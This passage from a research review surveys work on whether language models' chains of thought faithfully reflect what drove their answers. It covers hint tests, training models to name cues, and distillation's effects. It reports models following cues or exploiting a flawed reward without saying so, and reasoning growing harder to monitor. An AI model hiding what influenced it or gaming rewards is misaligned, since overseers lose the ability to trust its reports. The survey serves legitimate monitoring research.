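Jia and colleagues, who also designed training methods around this idea, checked the scores on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient scores also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but the KL-based necessity score ranked it lower.

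They attribute this to a bias in the score without identifying its source. The cause may be that the hint is still in the prompt when they block the chain. A model that openly writes "the professor suggests C" can then take the same suggestion straight from the prompt and answer C again, so its chain appears unnecessary. The KL-based shortcut score becomes erratic when a model is almost certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients.

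But the evidence for the gradient scores is thin. Comparing two models gives only one ranking, which a random score would get right half the time. Each share is also a sum over tokens with no correction for length, so a chain may get a larger share just because it is longer.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, either. The two models also differ in size and come from different generations of the Qwen family, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's lower rate may not be due to its training on R1's reasoning traces. Qwen3's developers also report using on-policy distillation or a similar method, so the other model isn't a clear example of training without a teacher.

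### Why the tests can disagree

A model may not need written reasoning to answer an easy question. If it has learned where fog forms, it will answer "marsh" even from an empty chain, so its reasoning is irrelevant by the cutting test. But erasing the fact about water vapor from its weights may change the answer, which would make the same reasoning faithful by the erasure test. Both results can be right, because the reasoning can describe knowledge that the model uses even when it doesn't write it down.

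*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the erasure test to chains that fail the hint test, and similarly argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might steer a model toward an argument for the suggested option, and the answer might then depend on that argument. The chain would still be incomplete, since it would not explain why the model settled on that argument. The disagreement is partly about whether a faithful chain must name every important cause of the answer, as Barez and colleagues hold, or whether the causes it does name must simply have affected the answer.

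Whether a model writes out its reasoning also depends on how hard the hint is to use. In *where does hint following and concealment arise*, Dhoot reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out their reasoning when a hint required computation. A model can copy an answer from the prompt in a single step, but it may need the chain of thought to hold intermediate results if it has to work the answer out from the hint.

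*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a general reason for this. Nearly all leading models use the transformer design, in which each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than those layers can handle, the model has to store intermediate results in the written chain. At least some of the reasoning must therefore pass through the text on hard enough problems, though the text is optional on easier ones.

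### The growth of unwritten reasoning

The range of problems that are easy in this sense is expanding. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, and that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved problems in the institute's math tests without writing out any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

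A month earlier, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had traced part of this change to the early stages of building a model. They found that models reason better without a written chain when the base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can instead make a model better able to control what its chain contains. Wang and colleagues consider both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

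When a model needs its chain for fewer problems, more of its answers will stay the same after researchers cut the chain or insert mistakes, even if its chains describe its reasoning as accurately as before. Researchers who compare an old model with a new one on the same questions could therefore mistake greater ability for less faithful reasoning. To avoid this, they would need to give each model problems that it can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

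## Training a model to state what influenced its answer

Suppose a model picks option B because the prompt mentions that a professor favors B, but its rationale gives a different reason. We could train the model to ignore the professor's opinion, or let it still follow the opinion but train it to say so in its rationale. The second approach lets readers see which answers depend on the professor's opinion, though it doesn't improve the answers.

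### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, take the second approach. They favor rationales that help a simulator predict how the model would answer a changed version of the question. Their method has five steps:

1. **Make pairs of inputs.** Take a question with two options and add a cue that favors one of them, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The same question without the cue is the counterfactual. In one pair, a man who can't pay for dinner sets fire to waste paper in a restaurant's restroom as a diversion. Both options find him guilty of arson, A because he had an unlawful purpose and B because he was reckless. The cue names a real Stanford professor and favors B.
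2. **Sample answers.** Qwen3-235B answered A without the cue and B with it. Its rationale for B noted that the professor is a neuroscientist and the question is a legal one, and then argued that the man was reckless.
3. **Let a simulator predict.** A second language model reads the cued question, the rationale and the answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the cue. This rationale points to B again, which is wrong.
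4. **Rewrite misleading rationales.** An untrained copy of the model receives both answers and a description of the cue. It writes a rationale that first argues for A and then gives the cue as the reason for switching to B. If the simulator still predicts wrongly, the copy tries again, up to ten times. If the cue had no effect, the new rationale has to state that instead.
5. **Train.** The model learns to write the good rationales and to avoid the misleading ones.

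Hase and Potts repeat steps 2 to 5 for up to six rounds. Leaving out a small constant, the loss for one question is

loss = −w × log p(good rationale and answer) − 0.4 × w × log [1 − p(bad rationale and answer)]

The weight w is 5 when the rationale made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, and lower otherwise. (The probability of any whole rationale is so close to zero that the second term would vanish, so it presumably applies token by token.)

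A high weight also trains the model to follow cues, because rationales mostly make a difference when the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models.

After training, Qwen3-235B argued for A on the arson question, wrote "I will defer to his judgment" and answered B. It also answered B before training, but it may never have worked out A when the cue was present. The training may therefore have changed the model's reasoning to fit the new kind of rationale, as well as changing the rationale to fit the reasoning.

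### Counting omissions and false claims

A rationale can omit a cue that changed the answer, or claim that a cue mattered when it didn't. The true-positive rate is the share of influenced answers that the simulator recognizes as influenced, and the true-negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it recognizes as uninfluenced. Hase and Potts use the geometric mean of the two:

G-mean = √(true-positive rate × true-negative rate)

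A model that never mentions a cue would have rates of about 0 and 1. Their ordinary average is 0.5, but their G-mean is 0.

On SNLI, the sentence pairs e-SNLI is based on, training raised GPT-OSS-120B's true-positive rate from 12% to 87%, while false claims stayed below 3%. If the true-negative rate is taken as 0.97, the G-mean (the geometric mean of the two rates) rose from 0.34 to 0.92, a gain of 58 points. The largest gain Hase and Potts report on their four main datasets is 48 points, so the 12% and 87% may come from an especially good run.

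### Where it works and where it fails

On inputs with cues, GPT-OSS-120B gained 31 to 48 points on those four datasets and about 35 on MMLU. Instructions helped much less. The best prompt, which told Qwen3-235B that a simulator would test its rationales, raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 from training. The models' accuracy usually changed by no more than two points.

These are G-means multiplied by 100, all for models trained on MMLU questions:

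| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ARC (school science) | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU, cues not used in training | 35 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues not used in training | 35 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues for an answer | 34 | 72 |
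| Qwen3-235B | MMLU, cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

The larger Qwen model gained more than the smaller one. But a 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest, so the benefit of size may level off early.

Hase and Potts also trained the model on cues against an answer, such as a code comment that marks an option as incorrect. It reached a perfect score on the training questions but only 57 on new ones. This is a worse failure than not transferring from one kind of cue to another, because the model had been trained on this kind. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

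Hase and Potts also tried the method without rewriting, which makes it reinforcement learning. The model writes eight rationales per question and learns from those that help the simulator. This took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78, while rewriting took two. Rewriting also did better on cues absent from the training set (81 against about 67) and kept rationales at around 135 words, whereas reinforcement learning lengthened them from 137 to 187. However, rewriting is easiest when one already knows the cue. On general questions it succeeded at most 70 to 80% of the time, so there they combined it with sampling 16 rationales per question.

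### Questions without a planted cue

For these general questions, a language model wrote the changed versions, for instance by asking for the least instead of the most. Training improved the simulator's predictions by only about 2 points.

In one example, a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the model must decide whether this implies that he is hiking. Before training, it answered no because he might be on a street. When the example was changed to put him on a mountain trail, the simulator predicted yes, but the model again answered no. After training, the model explained that he could just be standing there, which is as true on a trail as on a street.

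Rationales account for only part of those 2 points, because predictions also improve when a model's answers become easier to guess. To separate these effects, Hase and Potts used another simulator that saw the original answer but no rationale. The advantage of seeing the rationale grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On everyday moral judgments and law questions, the improvement came from more predictable answers, and on MMLU there was no improvement.

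A further experiment suggests why the gains were small. When the cue appeared only in the changed question, the model had to guess which cue to discuss in its rationale. A general question can change in many more ways, which makes the change harder to anticipate.

### Verbalization fine-tuning

An earlier method addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but did not appear in its chain of thought. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the chain Llama had written without the cue so that it acknowledged the cue and ended with the cued answer. They then fine-tuned Llama on the edited chains, which they call verbalization fine-tuning.

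Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward, which paid the model for choosing the wrong answers that cues pointed to. They were interested in the share of all answers that followed a cue without acknowledging it:

undetected share = (1 − acknowledgment rate) × share of answers that follow the cue

The results below are for five cues that were not part of the fine-tuning:

| Preparation | Acknowledgment rate before reinforcement learning | After | Undetected share after |
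|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore cues worked best at first, leaving an undetected share of 2.5%, compared with 6% for verbalization fine-tuning. But after training on the flawed reward, every model followed the cues almost without exception, and the one trained to ignore them did not mention that it was following them.

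The 94% is weak evidence that the model could tell when the cue had influenced it, because by that point it always followed the cue and could have scored 100% by claiming influence every time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, peaked at 77% during the reinforcement learning and then fell to 57%. The 43% is better evidence, because at that stage the model falsely claimed influence in only about 3% of uninfluenced cases.

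On a question without any cue, the fine-tuned model wrote that it was biased toward one of the first options. The hypothetical model that always picks the first option should write something similar. Turpin and colleagues could not tell whether the fine-tuned model really had this bias or had invented it.

In Hase and Potts' comparison on GPT-OSS-120B, their own method raised the G-mean by 27 points, and Turpin and colleagues' verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Hase and Potts reward a rationale for enabling a correct prediction and also train the model away from bad rationales, while Turpin and colleagues have a judge check whether the rationale acknowledges the cue. However, Turpin and colleagues designed their method as preparation for reinforcement learning, which more than doubled the acknowledgment rate, and Hase and Potts describe it as fine-tuning alone.

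### Consistency as a general goal

As Hase and Potts describe explanation-consistency training, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2024) generate rationales for other inputs that agree with the model's original rationale, then fine-tune the model on them. For example, GPT-4 explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, so a consistent training example would conclude that pork belly is hard to find there. If the model previously answered otherwise, this training changes its answer to fit its explanation, whereas Hase and Potts keep the answers and change the explanation.

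Consistency between an explanation and its answer is also easier to improve than faithfulness. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) measures consistency by how strongly an explanation supports its answer, and finds that more than 62% of language models' explanations are inconsistent. Training on pairs of better and worse explanations improved consistency by 43% to 292% but faithfulness by at most 9.7%.

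Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed making self-consistency a general goal of training. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't detect that a model changes its answer to please a user. They would add a term that scores responses to related inputs together:

goal = ordinary training goal + λ × average of φ

Here φ is 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they are not, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. One kind of consistency requires the answer to the arson question to stay the same whether or not the professor has an opinion. Another requires the model to describe its behavior accurately, so it may follow the professor's opinion if it acknowledges doing so.

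A mismatch between a model's description of its behavior and the behavior itself can be fixed by changing either one to fit the other. Pres and colleagues expect each fix to help with the other, because well-behaved models are easier to explain and models that explain themselves are easier to control. But Turpin and colleagues found that training Llama to ignore cues made it less likely to acknowledge the cues it still followed, which is a reason to doubt that better behavior makes models easier to explain.

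Pres and colleagues argue for their proposal but report no new experiments. They acknowledge that a model could become consistent by giving answers too cautious to contradict each other, so they keep the ordinary training goal. They also concede that consistent explanations can be dishonest and that plausible ones easily persuade people. A more speculative worry is that a model trained to describe itself consistently might form a picture of itself that helps it recognize when it is being tested. They reply that a model trained to explain its behavior faithfully might report an intention to deceive.

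### Has the model only learned what to mention?

A model could do well in these experiments without any general ability to recognize what influenced it. It might have learned to use phrases that work on one simulator, or to mention anything that resembles the cues it was trained on.

The first possibility is not very worrying for cues. Any reader would understand what happened from "I will defer to his judgment", and Hase and Potts got large gains with two different simulators, though a stricter test would train with one and score with the other. The possibility is more worrying for general questions. The only evidence that "he could be standing" is closer to the model's real reason than "he might be on a street" is that the standing explanation led the simulator to the right prediction.

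The tests on held-out cues are only limited evidence against the second possibility. Hase and Potts trained on cues such as a check mark, a fake answer key and a professor's opinion, and tested on others such as a memory from school, a desperate employee's plea and a Ouija board. The cues in both sets all name or mark an answer. Turpin and colleagues concede that their held-out cues also resemble the training ones.

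A model could even follow a simple rule and claim influence whenever its answer matches the suggested one. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) found that this rule achieves a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89 in their tests, because models seldom give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Most of Hase and Potts' cues also favor wrong answers. But about a fifth favor the right answer, which a capable model would usually have given anyway, so the rule would produce many false claims in those cases. Hase and Potts' model had a false-claim rate of under 3% on SNLI, which suggests that it was not just following the rule.

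Training transfers less well to different kinds of influence. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and rewarded a model for mentioning an insertion if and only if it changed the answer. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change the model's answer. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached as much as 0.69 on datasets not used in training. A Llama model trained on random insertions also improved somewhat on phrases expressing a user's opinion, but training on opinions did not help with random insertions, and a Qwen model showed no transfer in either direction. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between cues and general questions.

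A model can also learn to recognize an influence on its answer without learning to mention it. Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became good at this but still struggled to mention the insertion in their explanations. The same limit may apply to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which trains models to predict in one word whether a change to the input would alter their answer.

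Other results suggest that models learn more than a list of cues. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to describe how their answer would change without a cue, and reports that these descriptions track changes in the models' behavior even though the training examples stay fixed. Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen model on math problems without hints, using a method meant to make its answers depend on its chain of thought. When they later added wrong hints, the model followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did, but their influence remained visible in its chain of thought.

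### From the chain of thought to the final answer

Users often see only the final response, which may omit an acknowledgment made in the chain of thought. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a version of verbalization fine-tuning and asked it to end each response with a line naming what it had relied on. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the chain of thought but 0.50, or chance, in that line. Young had found a similar gap in how often the two mentioned hints. The brevity of final responses could explain that gap but not this one, because the model had a line set aside for naming what it had relied on.

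Zhou and colleagues therefore train that line directly. They withhold a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion, and sample four new answers. If at most one answer matches the suggestion, the suggestion counts as influential and the line must name it. If three or more match, the line must read "none". The training raised the final line's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Eleven leading models without such training scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

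Training on four types of information partly transferred to new types, such as a user's claim to be an expert. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at recognizing the influence of other types. Even the model trained on all four was wrong in about one response in six, mostly because it failed to distinguish agreeing with a source from depending on it.

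## What distillation does to the soundness of the student's reasoning

The usual distillation losses do not measure whether the student's statements are true or whether they explain its answer, so a student's answers could improve while its written reasoning gets worse. Two studies from 2026 tested this by comparing students before and after distillation. Accuracy rose in both, but the student made more false statements in one and attended less to the evidence it was given in the other.

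### Better medical answers, more false steps

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026; not the Jiang behind RORA) tested distillation on MedQA, a set of four-option questions from US medical licensing exams. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two rationales for each of 10,178 training questions, and the student, Qwen3-8B, learned to write them. The student then answered each of 1,273 new questions 64 times, and its most common answer was scored, a method called self-consistency. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% before distillation to 84.1% after, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

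They then took one rationale per question and split it into steps. The language model Kimi-K2.6 labeled each step correct, erroneous or uncertain. They instructed it to ignore how fluent or confident the step sounded. It saw only the question, the right answer and that one step, so a convincing rationale overall could not make up for a false claim.

step-error rate = erroneous steps / (erroneous steps + correct steps)

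This rate rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The rate for the teacher's own rationales on the test questions was 17.3%, so the student made many errors that its teacher would not have made. In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after distillation, but after distillation its discussion of another option confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

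The error rate rose partly because the student wrote fewer correct steps. Based on the published counts, erroneous steps per rationale rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 on average, while correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. A step counts as erroneous if any claim in it is false, so 50.3% is the share of steps with at least one false claim, not the share of claims that are false.

Different judges gave very different rates, but all of them found more errors after distillation:

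| Who judged the steps | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6, without the right answer | 28.8 | 46.2 | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7 | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2 | 26.0 | 12.7 |
| First clinician | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Second clinician | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

GLM and Hunyuan gave no verdict on more than half of the steps, so their results are not a reliable measure of the size of the increase. The clinicians' labels are the best check. Each clinician labeled the same 450 steps, 150 from each of the three sources, without knowing which model had written a step or how Kimi had labeled it. They agreed on 81.6% of the labels, and both found an increase of about 13 points. Most of the errors they marked were substantive medical falsehoods.

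### Why right answers don't guarantee right steps

The student's rationales contained more errors after distillation even when its answers were correct. On the 784 questions where the judged rationale ended in the right answer both before and after distillation, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Training another model only on the student's rationales that reached correct answers would therefore pass on many of the errors.

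The voting helps explain the large gain in accuracy. The share of single answers that were right rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. Distillation changed the vote from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the right option had already been in second place, so a few more votes could decide the question. Those votes count equally whether or not the reasoning behind them is true.

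Some of the increase in reasoning errors came from answer-conditioned rationales. When the teacher failed a question five times in a row, Jiang and colleagues showed it the right option and asked it to reason toward that option. This produced 870 of the 20,356 training rationales, or 4.3%. They retrained the student without these and judged its steps on 500 questions. The average increase in a question's error rate fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points, so the answer-conditioned rationales accounted for about a quarter of the increase.

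That is a large effect for so few rationales, though it fits the penalty that Lee and colleagues measured in mathematics. However, removing the hinted rationales also removed training examples for the questions that were hardest for the teacher, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hints from that of the questions. Hints also can't explain why a weaker teacher did less harm. When Qwen3-14B was the teacher, 11.0% of the rationales were hinted, but the student's error rate rose only to 41.1%, and its accuracy also rose less, to 78.8%.

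Jiang and colleagues suggest that checking the single-letter answer to a medical question leaves most of the student's rationale unchecked, including its claims about symptoms, mechanisms and the diseases it ruled out. A capable student can learn to write like an expert without the knowledge to get each of these claims right.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for medical codes. DeepSeek-R1 works down through the levels of a procedure code, from 81 to 81.3 to 81.36, while a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its output often stopped early or skipped this process. But the evidence comes from 40 responses that ended in wrong answers, which are the most likely to contain such failures.

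### Larger students, a weaker one, and mathematics

Jiang and colleagues repeated the procedure with other students and subjects. Accuracy here is for a single answer per question, and the first five rows use samples of 500 MedQA questions:

| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Step errors before | Step errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
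| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC Challenge | 92.6 | 94.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.6 | 6.7 | 11.3 |

The larger Qwen students also made more errors after distillation, but the increase was smaller. Mistral-7B, which started much weaker, seems to have improved in both respects. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's rationales supplying basic competence that the model still lacked. But the judge was uncertain about 14.9% of Mistral's steps after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were errors, the error rate would be 56.7%, which is no improvement.

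Little changed on the school-science questions of ARC Challenge. The student already knew most of the answers, and the rationales were short and closely tied to them.

For GSM8K, the judge checked for mistakes in arithmetic and logic. Jiang and colleagues treat this result as separate from their main finding because the teacher's steps had a higher error rate than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%), so the student had no sounder reasoning to learn from. Even so, the distilled student had more errors than either, and its accuracy barely changed. The increase in errors was much smaller than in medicine, and the judge was again uncertain about far more steps after distillation.

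They trained each student only once. They also did not train a student on its own correct rationales, which would have shown how much of the harm comes from imitating a teacher that knows more.

### Keeping the old answer when the document changes

A model can also make true statements while ignoring the evidence it was given. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, looked for this problem in students that answer questions about scientific papers. An ordinary test can't easily detect this problem, because a student that has memorized the right answer scores as well as one that uses the paper.

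They therefore made a second version of each document that supported a different answer. In one illustration, a paper reports that a proposed technique "improves calibration", and the edited version says it "worsens" calibration. They also changed any sentence that depended on the edited fact, and left the question and the rest of the document alone. Reviewers checked every test pair by hand.

Xu and colleagues call it evidence bypass when a student answers correctly from the original document and then gives the same answer after the edit:

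bypass rate = questions with the old answer on both documents / questions answered correctly from the original

The student was Qwen3-4B and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These are the results on QASPER, a set of questions about language-technology papers. The last column gives the share of the student's relevant claims that the document supports:

| Training | Correct, original document | Correct, edited document | Bypass | Supported claims |
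|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers alone | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's rationales | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| On-policy distillation with document pairs | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

The bypass rate covers only questions the student answered correctly from the original. Out of every 100 questions overall, the student kept an outdated answer on about 10 before training and about 19 after on-policy distillation. Training on answers alone had a small effect in the same direction, so some of the increase does not come from the teacher.

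When Xu and colleagues reworded the key passage without changing its meaning, accuracy rose with training almost as much as it did on the original passages, so the student had not simply become sensitive to any change in wording. When they deleted the evidence, the share of cases in which the student correctly declined to answer fell from 22.0% to 14.4%.

The questions were divided into four groups by how strongly the student, before distillation and without a document, preferred the original answer. Distillation raised bypass from 12% to 17% in the group with the weakest preference and from 29% to 49% in the group with the strongest.

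The training data do little to teach the student to distinguish remembering an answer from reading it in the document. Each question comes with one document, and the remembered answer is usually the same as the one in the document. Xu and colleagues prove that a student could match the training data perfectly without using the documents, but their experiment doesn't show that this happens inside the network. They also report no bypass rate for the teacher, so the student may have copied the habit of bypassing the documents from the teacher or developed it during training.

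### Showing the teacher the decisive passage

The largest improvement came from giving the teacher more information. When Xu and colleagues pointed the teacher to the exact passage that settled the question, the student's accuracy reached 60.6% on the original documents and 52.6% on the edited ones. Bypass fell to 14.8%, below the rate before training, and 76.0% of the student's claims had support. The student never received this help. Telling the teacher only which paragraphs to look at had a similar but smaller effect, with a bypass rate of 22.8%.

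Showing a teacher the answer has worked much less well. When Ma and colleagues replaced the right answer in such a teacher's prompt with another one, the teacher gave the replacement as its own answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. If the teacher had worked out its answers independently, the swap would rarely have changed them.

The decisive passage often contains the answer too, so the difference must lie in what the student can learn from it. Because the passage is in the student's document, a teacher that relies on it can train the student to read that part. An answer that appears only in the teacher's prompt gives the student nothing to look for. The drawback is that someone has to mark the decisive passage in every training document.

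### Training on pairs of documents

Xu and colleagues' own remedy is to train on both versions of a document. The student answers the question from each one, and the teacher, which sees the same version, scores every token as usual. A second term compares the two possible answers, where s(answer | document) is the average log probability per token that the student gives an answer:

pair loss = max[0, m − s(old | original) + s(new | original)] + max[0, m − s(new | edited) + s(old | edited)]

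Each document's own answer has to score higher than the other answer by at least the margin m, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.2. Suppose the edited document's answer is "worsens", but the student gives it a score of −0.9 and gives "improves" a score of −0.5. The second part of the loss is then 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.6. A student that ignored the document would give the answers the same scores both times, so its total loss could never be zero.

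Pair training, shown in the last row of the table, recovered 3.5 of the 5.3 points (66%) that the student had lost on the edited documents after on-policy distillation, and lowered its score on the originals by half a point. Across two datasets and two sizes of student, it recovered 54 to 66% of the loss and kept 80 to 85% of the gain. But the student still used evidence less well than before distillation by every measure in the table.

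The extra term improves accuracy on the edited documents. Without it, training on the pairs reduced bypass to 27.2% but reached only 38.5% accuracy on those documents, as the student gave up the old answer more often without finding the new one. Fine-tuning on the pairs' correct answers, with no teacher, did almost as well as the full method on edited documents (42.0%) and had slightly less bypass (25.3%). Most of the improvement seems to come from training on two right answers to the same question, which requires carefully checked pairs of documents.

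### Why neither result measures faithfulness

The medical study measured whether the student's statements are true, and the document study mainly measured whether the student's answer follows the evidence. Neither property makes a rationale faithful. For example, a student could change its answer whenever the document changes and still give an invented reason for it. Both papers state that they did not measure whether the rationale reflects the model's internal reasoning.

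Jiang and colleagues cut each rationale short after every step and measured the probability the student then assigned to its eventual answer. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original student and 0.64 in the distilled one, which also settled on its answer slightly later. The distilled student may therefore have depended more on its reasoning, even though that reasoning contained more errors. Alternatively, it may just have become less sure of its answers without reasoning.

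A student model can also write correct steps and then give a wrong answer. A small Llama model that Bhambri and colleagues trained on correct reasoning did this on up to 94.76% of the samples from one dataset, but on only 5.5% from another.

Some papers on distillation use the word "faithfulness" in a different sense. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether a student's rationale supports its answer, and reports the share that pass as "faithfulness". A rationale can pass this test without influencing the answer. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measures fidelity, the similarity between a student's reasoning and its teacher's, which is also distinct from faithfulness. On GSM8K, the fidelity of a 0.5-billion-parameter student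 was 47.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 51.4% with distillation.

### Do students inherit faithfulness?

A direct test would use the same hints to compare how often the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterward each acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. It would also have to count false acknowledgments.

Even this would not show that faithfulness came from the teacher, since any training on long rationales might have the same effect. A better test would use two teachers of similar ability, one of them trained to acknowledge what influences it, using Hase and Potts's method. Both would write rationales for ordinary questions without hints. If the trained teacher's student then acknowledged hints more often than the other student, it would have inherited more than a phrase it had seen in training.

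The closest published test seems to be by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They gave hints to three students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and to ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and the other was an answer key in tags that looked like metadata. The table shows how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer, in percent and corrected for random changes:

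| Model | Professor, CommonsenseQA | Professor, GPQA | Tags, CommonsenseQA | Tags, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 42 | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 34 | 51 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 33 | 43 | 41 | 17 |

The distilled students acknowledged the professor much more often, but the two smaller ones almost never acknowledged the tags, so they did not learn from R1 a general habit of naming what influenced them.

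It is also unclear whether the students learned this from R1 in particular. Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, acknowledged the professor in 40 to 42% of cases, so any long reasoning may have this effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test R1 itself, and the ordinary models they tested are related to the students but are not the same models before distillation. Jia and colleagues' acknowledgment rates for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B have the same limitations.

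Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that distilled students changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for the other models. They conclude that these students rely heavily on their chains of thought. But the initial answers were often no better than guesses. Without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 19% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, but 86% on a law-school reading test. It may simply have had trouble answering immediately in some formats.

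*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) provides more evidence that the reasoning matters. It reports that small changes to the internal activity of distilled R1 models while they process their reasoning can flip the final answer. But in the two smaller students that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, chains of reasoning that never acknowledged the hint often made the hinted answer steadily more likely as they went on.

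Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared distilled and ordinary Qwen models. At each step, they estimated from the hidden states whether the model had settled on the right answer, and checked whether the text had stated it. The hidden states and the text agreed on 72% of steps for both 7-billion-parameter models. Among the 14-billion-parameter models, agreement was higher for the distilled one (56% against 50%). Among the largest models, it was lower for the distilled one (56% against 66%), almost entirely because of one test. These results show no consistent effect of distillation on faithfulness. Agreement is also a rough measure, because a model that never comes near the right answer, internally or in writing, gets a perfect score.

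They did not test the teacher either. DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 and its students, and the models those students started from are public too, so other researchers could give all of them the same hints.
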